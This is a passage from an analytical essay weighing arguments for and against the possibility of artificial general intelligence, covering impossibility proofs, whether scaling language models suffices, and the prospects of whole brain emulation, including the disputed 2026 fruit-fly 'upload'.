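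It is also unclear why general intelligence would require the ability to see that one's own Gödel sentence is true. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers could never lead to superintelligence because they could never create machines that compute what the computers themselves cannot. Chalmers answered that if people are equivalent to ordinary computers, so are mice, apes and Einstein. A great deal of intelligence can evidently fit within the limits of computation.

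### Dreyfus and embodied skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of following rules. A cyclist cannot list the rules that keep her upright, and a good cook can tell that a sauce is ready without consulting a definition. Dreyfus thought that such everyday skill comes from having a body and being familiar with a situation, and that all other thinking depends on it. Programmers at the time were trying to write knowledge as explicit rules, which would need further rules about when to apply them.

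Dreyfus was largely right about that method, but his argument does not apply to every machine. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works without explicit symbols, as a neural network does. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and people do not write the rules these systems use to recognise a face or finish a sentence.

The remaining objection is that intelligence requires a body. Chalmers answered other critics who raised it by saying that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can build them in. They could put an AI in a robot and let it live among other intelligent beings, or simulate a body and its surroundings along with the brain. Either would be harder than building a disembodied system, but neither seems impossible.

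Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a stronger version of the objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it. Text probably does leave out most of it, but a robot that learned by trial and error would generate its own data, much as a child does, and would not need anyone to put the skill into words.

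### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have a broader argument as well. Philosophy News described their book as a kind of descendant of Dreyfus's. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keep the core argument of the first, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons:

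1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. A computer can only run mathematical models.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Therefore, no computer can have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. In a complex system, the parts and their roles change over time, energy keeps flowing in, the boundary with the environment shifts, and small initial differences can lead to large ones later. They contrast this with what they call logic systems, such as a normally functioning nuclear reactor, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations.

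In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone started with £100, the average after 100 rounds would be about £13,000, while the typical player would have about 50 pence.

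Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning fails for a related reason. A trained model is reliable only when new situations come from the same distribution as its training data, and people keep meeting situations that don't. But the gamble they use as an example is non-ergodic, and it can be simulated with a coin and a calculator. They say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. If they are right, something other than non-ergodicity must make the brain impossible to model.

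One argument that a machine could have general intelligence is that brains are physical systems and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, answer that the second claim is a conjecture, not a theorem. They argue that nobody can obtain the right equations for the brain, or measure the starting state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They add that they never said its behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew those equations.

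This reply makes their position more defensible, but it also changes what "impossible" means. On this account, the obstacle to AGI is a limit on what people can find out, rather than logic or the laws of nature. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that the first edition showed at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, since it often referred to "existing" or "known" methods. Smith himself said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. He and Landgrebe think human minds cannot create such mathematics, but this is a prediction rather than a proven result.

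### Copying a brain and matching what it does

Another problem for Landgrebe and Smith is that AGI does not require a copy of anyone's brain. In a review of the first edition, Simon (2023) compares the brain to a hurricane. Meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, but they cannot build one that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Mind uploading might require something like that impossible forecast because it has to reproduce one person's mind, whereas AGI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence.

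Rapaport similarly points out that two programs can give the same answers by different methods. Most AI researchers aim to match what people can do, however the machine does it. People also vary in ability and make mistakes, so an AGI only has to perform within the human range. Likewise, a self-driving car can be a better driver than most of us without a mathematical proof that it is safe.

Landgrebe and Smith (2024) deny that they demanded perfection. They say that nobody knows how to model, even approximately, a foraging parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem without trial and error. They also argue that producing output like that of a complex system does not make a machine a complex system, just as giving fluent answers does not make ChatGPT intelligent.

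If AGI is defined by what a system can do, though, a close enough resemblance is sufficient. The evolution argument, despite its weaknesses, is also relevant to Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineers can build a device to order only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Evolution produced parrots without such a model. Similarly, engineers who train a neural network specify a learning process and then find out what the trained network can do, which often surprises them.

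Because Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI, a single example would refute them. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that current language models already qualify, on the grounds that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Landgrebe and Smith reply that high test scores often reflect leaked answers. They cite an OpenAI audit that found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. They acknowledge that a bad test does not show that models lack the ability.

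They also predict that machines will fail tests that are continually renewed with material absent from their training. ARC-AGI-3 is not quite such a test, but the steep rise in scores on its unfamiliar games during 2026 is hard to reconcile with a general inability to handle anything new.

### From possible to likely

The arguments that AGI is impossible fail, and the existence of brains is a strong reason to think it is possible. It is therefore unreasonable to be certain that engineers could never build it.

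Even if AGI is possible in principle, it may not be likely. It could need more computing power than anyone will ever have, as some researchers claim about learning it from data. Chalmers wrote that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that the failure of so many reasonable predictions should change people's beliefs. He still thought, on balance, that AI would eventually be possible.

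An argument that AGI is possible may also support a different method from the one people are using. Even if the emulation argument is sound, it provides almost no evidence about whether training larger language models will produce AGI, just as the existence of birds did not show that any particular design of aeroplane would fly.

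## Whether today's methods can reach general intelligence

Most leading AI companies are relying on one design, a very large neural network trained first on text and then on problems. Some sceptics claim to have proved that nobody could reach AGI by training a system on data about people. Others think it might be possible in theory but argue that present systems learn too slowly, or depend too heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check.

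### The case for present methods

A large language model begins as a network trained to predict the next word in a passage of text. After each prediction, training adjusts the network slightly to make the right word more likely. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that the predictions improve in a regular way as developers use more data, more computing power and larger networks. This gave companies a reason to pay for ever larger training runs.

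Predicting text mainly teaches a model to continue what people have written. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works best where answers are easy to check, as with calculations or code that can be tested. Developers also let models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so they can abandon an approach that fails and try another.

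The best evidence for this combination comes from mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems written by mathematicians. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The later score is on a corrected set of problems, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could hardly explain such a large rise.

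AI systems have also begun to work on unsolved problems. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that OpenAI announced in September that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Up to 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it, using computing that cost many millions of dollars. In October OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts. Some of the results may be wrong, but Klainerman, a mathematician who is sceptical about AGI, accepts that many are correct.

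Progress outside mathematics has been less even. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an AI can carry out tasks on a computer. When Yuan and colleagues launched it in June 2026, the best system fully completed only 20.6 per cent of the tasks. That figure predates GPT-6 Astra, though, and low scores on ARC-AGI-3 went out of date quickly.

The argument that today's methods can reach general intelligence is an extrapolation. These methods have improved performance in so many areas that they may eventually do so in all of them. A proof that they cannot get there would defeat this argument, no matter how fast their scores were rising.

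### A claimed proof that AGI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that learning from data cannot, in a realistic amount of time, produce a program that thinks like a person. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so such a program could exist.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer's task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

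Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

A(s) is what the program does in situation s. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in that situation. n is the length of the situation's description in bits, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as n grows. If a person might show any of 10 behaviours out of 1,000 possible ones, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do a little better.

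Dr Ingenia also has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and the method doesn't even have to find one reliably. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible under these conditions, it must also be infeasible for real engineers.

"Intractable" has a technical meaning here. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². If no such method exists, the problem is intractable, and the number of steps may grow exponentially, as 2^n does. When n is 10, n² is 100 and 2^n is about 1,000. When n is 100, n² is only 10,000, but 2^n is about 10^30. An intractable problem may therefore be easy to solve when it is small but take too many steps to be practical when it is large.

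The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem already known to be intractable:

1. Take a source of examples in which each string of n bits comes with a label, 0 or 1. Someone guarantees that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that working out which of these is the case is intractable.
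3. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Give it the examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, it almost certainly doesn't.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

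Like similar results, the proof assumes something widely believed but unproven, roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but cannot be found quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys".

### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

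Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof goes wrong when it replaces human behaviour with Hirahara's labelled strings. A method that solves Hirahara's problem has to work for every pattern of strings and labels that a computer can generate quickly. Dr Ingenia only needs a method that works on people, so the difficulty of Hirahara's problem does not show that Dr Ingenia's task is difficult.

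Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Some patterns are probably unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it. But van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour contains patterns like this.

Guerzhoy's clearest argument is that the proof would rule out things computers already do. If we replaced "human behaviour" with "the labels on photographs" throughout, the mathematics would stay the same, and the proof would imply that no computer could learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey is intractable, although it is trivially easy.

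A possible defence of the proof is that people with pen and paper can, in principle, carry out any computation, including ones whose results are unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people's behaviour includes arbitrary computations, and he notes that the pattern might be much easier to learn if the data included the written working. Some cases would still be impossible, such as learning to predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key. But nobody else could predict those messages either, so this failure would not count against an AI.

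A successful repair would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Engineers designed the networks that first did well on ImageNet to suit images, and a different design might suit human behaviour.

As it stands, the proof shows only that no method can quickly learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But Guerzhoy also says that nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Van Rooij maintains her position, and Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes her in 2026 as saying that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

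The claim that existing systems fail even Dr Ingenia's very low standard is also hard to believe. Chatbots usually give sensible answers to questions, which a random string of letters almost never does, so they seem to beat chance easily. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, and that success in simple ones is compatible with it. That is correct, but the theorem does not establish how complex situations must be before systems fail the standard, and they might have to be far more complex than anything people deal with.

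### How much practice an AI needs

Many sceptics make a similar claim without proof. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts their arguments by the kind of limit they invoke and finds that a surprising number are about learning. Sceptics who make these arguments accept, or at least don't deny, that a large enough network could do what a person does, but they doubt that it could learn to do so from a feasible amount of data.

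Yann LeCun argues that intelligence requires a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that a system can use to predict the results of its actions, and that language models do not have one. Mathematical results suggest that a sufficiently large network could represent a world model, so the dispute is about whether a network can acquire one from text alone. LeCun's position on language models hasn't softened. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reported in September 2026 that he called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI can reach it by another route.

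*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, estimates how much faster people learn than AI, using the example of AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first studied a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have practised for only 23 years. On these figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

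The comparison is a little unfair, because people come to the game with senses and instincts shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but the gap would still be huge after any reasonable correction. The essay also concludes from this gap that companies cannot make up for slow learning with more computing. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as companies already have would require a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

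This is a good argument against only scaling up today's methods. It is weaker as a forecast, because engineers can also find better ways to use the computing they have. The best systems improved greatly between November 2025 and September 2026, though no company built anything close to a million data centres in that time.

The essay also concludes that AI systems will perform poorly whenever a situation differs much from their training. Astra's efficiency at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against this. Training a model can take an enormous amount of data, but the trained model may then learn something new very quickly, at least if it is as simple as these games.

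AlphaStar could not keep learning over weeks or months of play, because its training had finished. Some top StarCraft players suspected that it stopped climbing the rankings because the few people at its level met it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. The essay suggests that the machine would have the advantage in a match of five games, but the human would have it in a match of 100 games over a month. The 2026 results do not answer this objection, because short games and mathematics problems end too quickly to test learning over such periods.

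### Work that nobody can mark

Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check many answers and some entire proofs. Much other work can't be checked this way. A psychotherapist may not know for months whether a session helped, and privacy rules leave few transcripts to learn from. Business and political negotiations also often take place in private.

Klainerman thinks the same problem affects the most important scientific discoveries. Training always needs an objective, such as predicting the next word or passing a test, and he asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He also points out that published work records ideas only after their authors have put them into words, so a model trained on it has no access to the thinking that produced the ideas.

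The second point applies mainly to imitation, because a model that finds its own solutions through reinforcement learning does not need a record of how people found theirs. The question about objectives is harder, but human evolution partly answers it. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, yet their descendants discovered calculus, so a process that optimises one thing can produce minds that do something else. No one knows whether training on checkable problems will do this, and success in mathematics is only indirect evidence that it will.

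In November 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum essay claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and that a millionfold increase in data and computing would probably not change this. If Klainerman is right that many of the new proofs are correct, this prediction failed in less than a year, because language models have since produced a good number of such ideas.

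Klainerman sets a higher standard and thinks the recent AI results do not show that machines can do what Évariste Galois did in the nineteenth century. Niels Henrik Abel had proved that no general formula of the familiar kind solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Galois explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible.

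Klainerman is right that solving a famous problem is different from inventing a fruitful concept. But a proof can contain a new concept, as he acknowledges, and it may take years to see which of the new proofs do. Mathematicians were also slow to recognise the importance of Galois's work.

### Whether scaling is enough

Many AI researchers shared these doubts before the results of 2026. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Sublime (2025) also concludes in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations.

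Someone could have answered "very unlikely" in the survey and still expected AGI soon, if they thought it would come from larger models plus one new idea, such as a good method of continual learning. It is also unclear how much a system can change before it stops being a "current approach". Within a few years, developers added long reasoning and much more reinforcement learning to language models. Sceptics can cite these additions as proof that scaling was not enough, though optimists can see them as part of the same method.

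This ambiguity makes some sceptical claims difficult to test. The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" is clearer than most, if taken literally. Guerzhoy reads it as comparing them with older programs that chose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. Such a program cannot add numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may be too far back. Today's models could not have produced long, correct proofs with this limit, so the comparison is wrong on this reading.

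Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reported in September 2026 that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that Astra was an AGI. His position is easier to defend. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI, and the OSWorld results and the lack of long-term learning are good reasons to agree with them. But this is a claim about one model, and it would be true even if a model built by the same methods became an AGI the following year.

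Other claims are so open-ended that no result could count against them. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. They could therefore count any failed test as support for their view and dismiss any passed test as too easy. The Effective Altruism Forum essay predicts that the valuations of AI companies will crash but gives no date, so the prediction could always come true later. Its forecast of a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is much more useful, because AGI by then would be strong evidence against it.

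Optimists' claims can be just as hard to test if they answer every failure by saying that the next model will be larger. Guerzhoy doubts that a theorem will settle the matter for either side. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, it will probably be before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

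## What it would take to emulate a brain

Brain emulation would avoid the question of whether a machine can learn general intelligence from data, because engineers would copy a brain that already has it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the best-known plan, written after a workshop in Oxford with neuroscientists, computer scientists and other experts. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the problem was formidable, but that its goal was clear enough to judge how far away success was. They did not think this was true of AI.

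*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as something that reproduces the internal processes that cause a brain's behaviour, while a simulation may reproduce only the behaviour. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

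### From tissue to a running model

The procedure in the 2008 roadmap goes roughly as follows:

1. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place, then cut it into extremely thin slices.
2. Microscopes photograph every slice. The workshop's participants thought each image point should cover about 5 by 5 nanometres of a slice 50 nanometres thick, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.
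3. Software lines up the images, corrects distortions, fills in missing data and traces each neuron from slice to slice.
4. Software then identifies the types of cells and synapses, which are the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, and estimates how each of them behaves.
5. A computer runs equations that update the state of every part from moment to moment.
6. Programmers connect the model to a simulated body in simulated surroundings, or to a robot, so that it has something to sense and a way to act.

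This procedure destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom considered ways of scanning a living one but expected them to be much harder.

To emulate a brain, neuroscientists would have to know which of its features affect what it does, but they wouldn't have to understand how it thinks. Similarly, a person can copy out a book in a language they can't read, as long as they can tell the letters from the stains.

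Zanichelli and colleagues add an earlier step, recording the brain's activity while the animal is alive. Two neurons with the same connections may respond differently to the same signal, and recordings help modellers work out how each one responds. Modellers can also compare the finished model with the recordings.

### How much detail the model needs

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a computer could model a brain. The table groups some of them together.

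| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7–9 | Proteins, gene activity, and where proteins sit in the cell |
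| 10 | Individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements of levels 8 and 9.

A more detailed model needs more computing power because it tracks more quantities and updates them more often. The simplest level 4 model treats a neuron as a single point with one voltage. At level 5 the neuron has several compartments, each with its own voltage and currents, and at level 6 each compartment also has a concentration for every relevant chemical. A model with millisecond steps updates each quantity 1,000 times a second. Following fast processes inside cells might require microsecond steps, which alone would multiply the work by 1,000.

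Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain would take 300,000 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron, based on neuron models with one compartment and with five. The whole brain would need about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One of the best AI chips is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory.

If human neurons had the same requirements, a human brain would need up to about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, the amount in 4,500 to 9,000 of those chips. AI companies already run data centres with more chips than that, but the chips would also have to exchange signals quickly enough, which is harder than doing the arithmetic. At the finest level of detail, storing a single byte for each of the brain's roughly 10^26 particles would take tens of billions of times as much memory.

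Emulation is therefore practical only if a fairly coarse model can summarise everything important that happens at the finer levels. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing what happens to its bits, without modelling the electric currents in its circuits. In turbulent water, the smallest eddies affect the largest, so there is no scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains also lack scale separation.

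Even with scale separation, an emulation would not predict exactly what the original brain would have done, because brains probably contain chaotic processes that would soon make even an excellent copy behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the copy behave as the original might have if it had experienced the same random disturbances. This partly answers Simon's worry that uploading would require an impossible forecast, although the emulation would still have to start with one particular person's memories and habits.

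### Progress from worms to people

Neuroscientists have made much more progress with small animals than with large ones. The table shows the state of the field in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *C. elegans* is a tiny worm with 302 neurons, and a connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections.

| Organism | Activity recorded at one time | Connectome | Models |
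|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 50% of neurons | About ten complete maps | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain scanned, with checking under way | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete adult maps | Whole brain, tested mainly on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 1 million neurons, or 1% | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex |
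| Human | Very small samples from patients | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Simplified simulations that test the hardware |

No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, the share Zanichelli and colleagues require to call something "whole brain". The recordings with the best coverage typically capture between 1 and 30 images a second, too few to show each time a neuron fires, and they last minutes or hours.

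The maps have continued to improve. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* also describes a preliminary dataset of both activity and wiring from the same zebrafish, which modellers badly need but rarely get. In June 2026 *Nature* published a fly map that includes connections between the nervous system and the rest of the body. Earlier maps had left these out, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

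The fly brain has 139,255 neurons and the human brain about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. The whole human brain is about 1.4 million times the size of the human sample in the table. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in that sample but had fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons.

Mapping has become far cheaper, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first *C. elegans* map cost $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion to map and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The cost today would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. If the cost per neuron fell by another factor of 165, a human map would cost about $52 billion.

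The images would also need a lot of storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would take up about 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes, and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression methods reduce such data by a factor of up to 128, which would still leave at least 16 million terabytes for a human brain.

Scanning time depends on the number of microscopes used. At the resolution that the 2007 workshop recommended, a human brain contains about 10^21 image points. One microscope capturing a billion points a second, a speed chosen only for illustration, would take about 36,000 years, so a thousand would take 36 years. Because preserved tissue can be stored until it is scanned, slow scanning is more an expense than a fundamental obstacle. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light can reveal finer detail, has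 imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at a lower resolution.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Even a perfect connectome would leave modellers without much of the information they need:

- **Synaptic strength.** The number of synapses between two neurons gives only a rough idea of how strongly one affects the other, which also depends on the receptors at each synapse.
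- **Neuromodulators.** Chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond.
- **Glia.** These are brain cells other than neurons, and nobody knows how much detail about them an emulation would need.
- **Molecular state.** Electron microscopes reveal little about which proteins and ion channels a neuron has.
- **Plasticity.** A map made at one moment does not include the rules by which experience changes connections.

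Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much wiring alone can explain about brain function. They modeled the fruit fly's central brain using its connectome and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. In this leaky integrate-and-fire model, each neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

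The model worked surprisingly well. When Shiu and colleagues activated its sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed also became active. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, the motor neuron responded in only 1 of 100 simulations, which shows that the response depended heavily on the fly's particular wiring.

The model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Usnea would have no effect on feeding. When Shiu and colleagues stopped real Usnea neurons from processing neuropeptides, a class of chemical messengers, flies behaved much as they did when the neurons were silent, so Usnea probably relies on chemical signals that the model did not include. The model also did badly with some inhibitory neurons. In a living brain, these can quieten neurons that are already active, but every neuron in the model was silent until stimulated.

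Memory probably depends mainly on synapses. The standard view is that learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and that long-term memories persist in the resulting pattern. These memories do not seem to need continuous electrical activity, since patients whose brains have no detectable electrical activity during deep-cooling surgery usually keep them. A sufficiently detailed scan might therefore capture a person's memories. But neuroscientists do not know how much molecular detail a scan would have to record at each synapse, or whether changes elsewhere in the cell also matter.

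Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing an emulation directly by training an animal, scanning its brain and seeing whether the emulation remembers the training. Nobody has an emulation good enough to try this.

### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked around a sandpit, groomed itself and ate pieces of banana, with a flickering display of a fly's brain alongside. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal". The announcement and video reached millions of people.

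Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more modest account. The team had combined three previously published systems: the brain model by Shiu, who had since joined Eon; a model of the fly's visual system; and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. When virtual dust lands on the fly's antennae, for example, the program activates the corresponding touch neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads through the wiring to a pair of neurons that trigger grooming in real flies. The program reads their activity and makes the body groom, which changes what the fly senses next.

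However, the brain model does not generate the leg movements. Eon reads only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. These signals set things such as speed and direction, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the steps. Eon's model contained none of the nerve cord neurons that do this in a living fly. There are about 15,000 of them, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay on the Substack *Preserving Hope*.

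Eon also acknowledged that the visual activity had little influence on the simulated fly's behaviour and that the team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand. The brain model has no plasticity, so the fly cannot form long-term memories.

Andregg claimed that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The figure probably comes from the earlier paper by Shiu and colleagues, who found that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with their experiments. But those predictions concerned the effects of activating or silencing particular neurons in a model without a body, so the figure does not measure how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real one.

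Many of the predictions were also easy to get right. In one experiment, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron in real flies, and only 14 types made the flies extend their proboscises. Someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right in 87 per cent of cases. The model was right in 95 per cent, which may explain why Human Progress's *The first multi behavior brain upload* gives that figure instead of 91 per cent. Outside this experiment, 84 per cent of the model's predictions were right. This is a good result for such a simple model, but it isn't evidence that anyone had uploaded a fly.

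Some of the strongest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, compared the fly to a puppet. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with ready-made routines for walking and grooming can turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour. It adds that the lights in the video came from the visual model, which does not represent the brain of any particular fly.

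The *Preserving Hope* essay makes the same point with a simple script: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. A body following this script would look much like the fly in the video.

Andregg replied to this kind of criticism by saying that uploading comes in degrees. The essay counters that this would make any brain model that uses real wiring a partial upload, including Shiu's before Eon gave it a body, and the word would lose its meaning. Shiu seemed to concede a good deal when he told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

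### Why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, neuroscientists at the University of Washington showed that lifelike movement can prove very little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body. The worm has no legs, so none of its wiring could have evolved to control a fly's six legs.

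Brunton and colleagues fed signals about the position of the fly's legs and body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, using reinforcement learning with recordings of real walking flies as the target. They never adjusted the worm's connections, yet the creature walked very realistically. All the learning took place in the network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, and they think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm.

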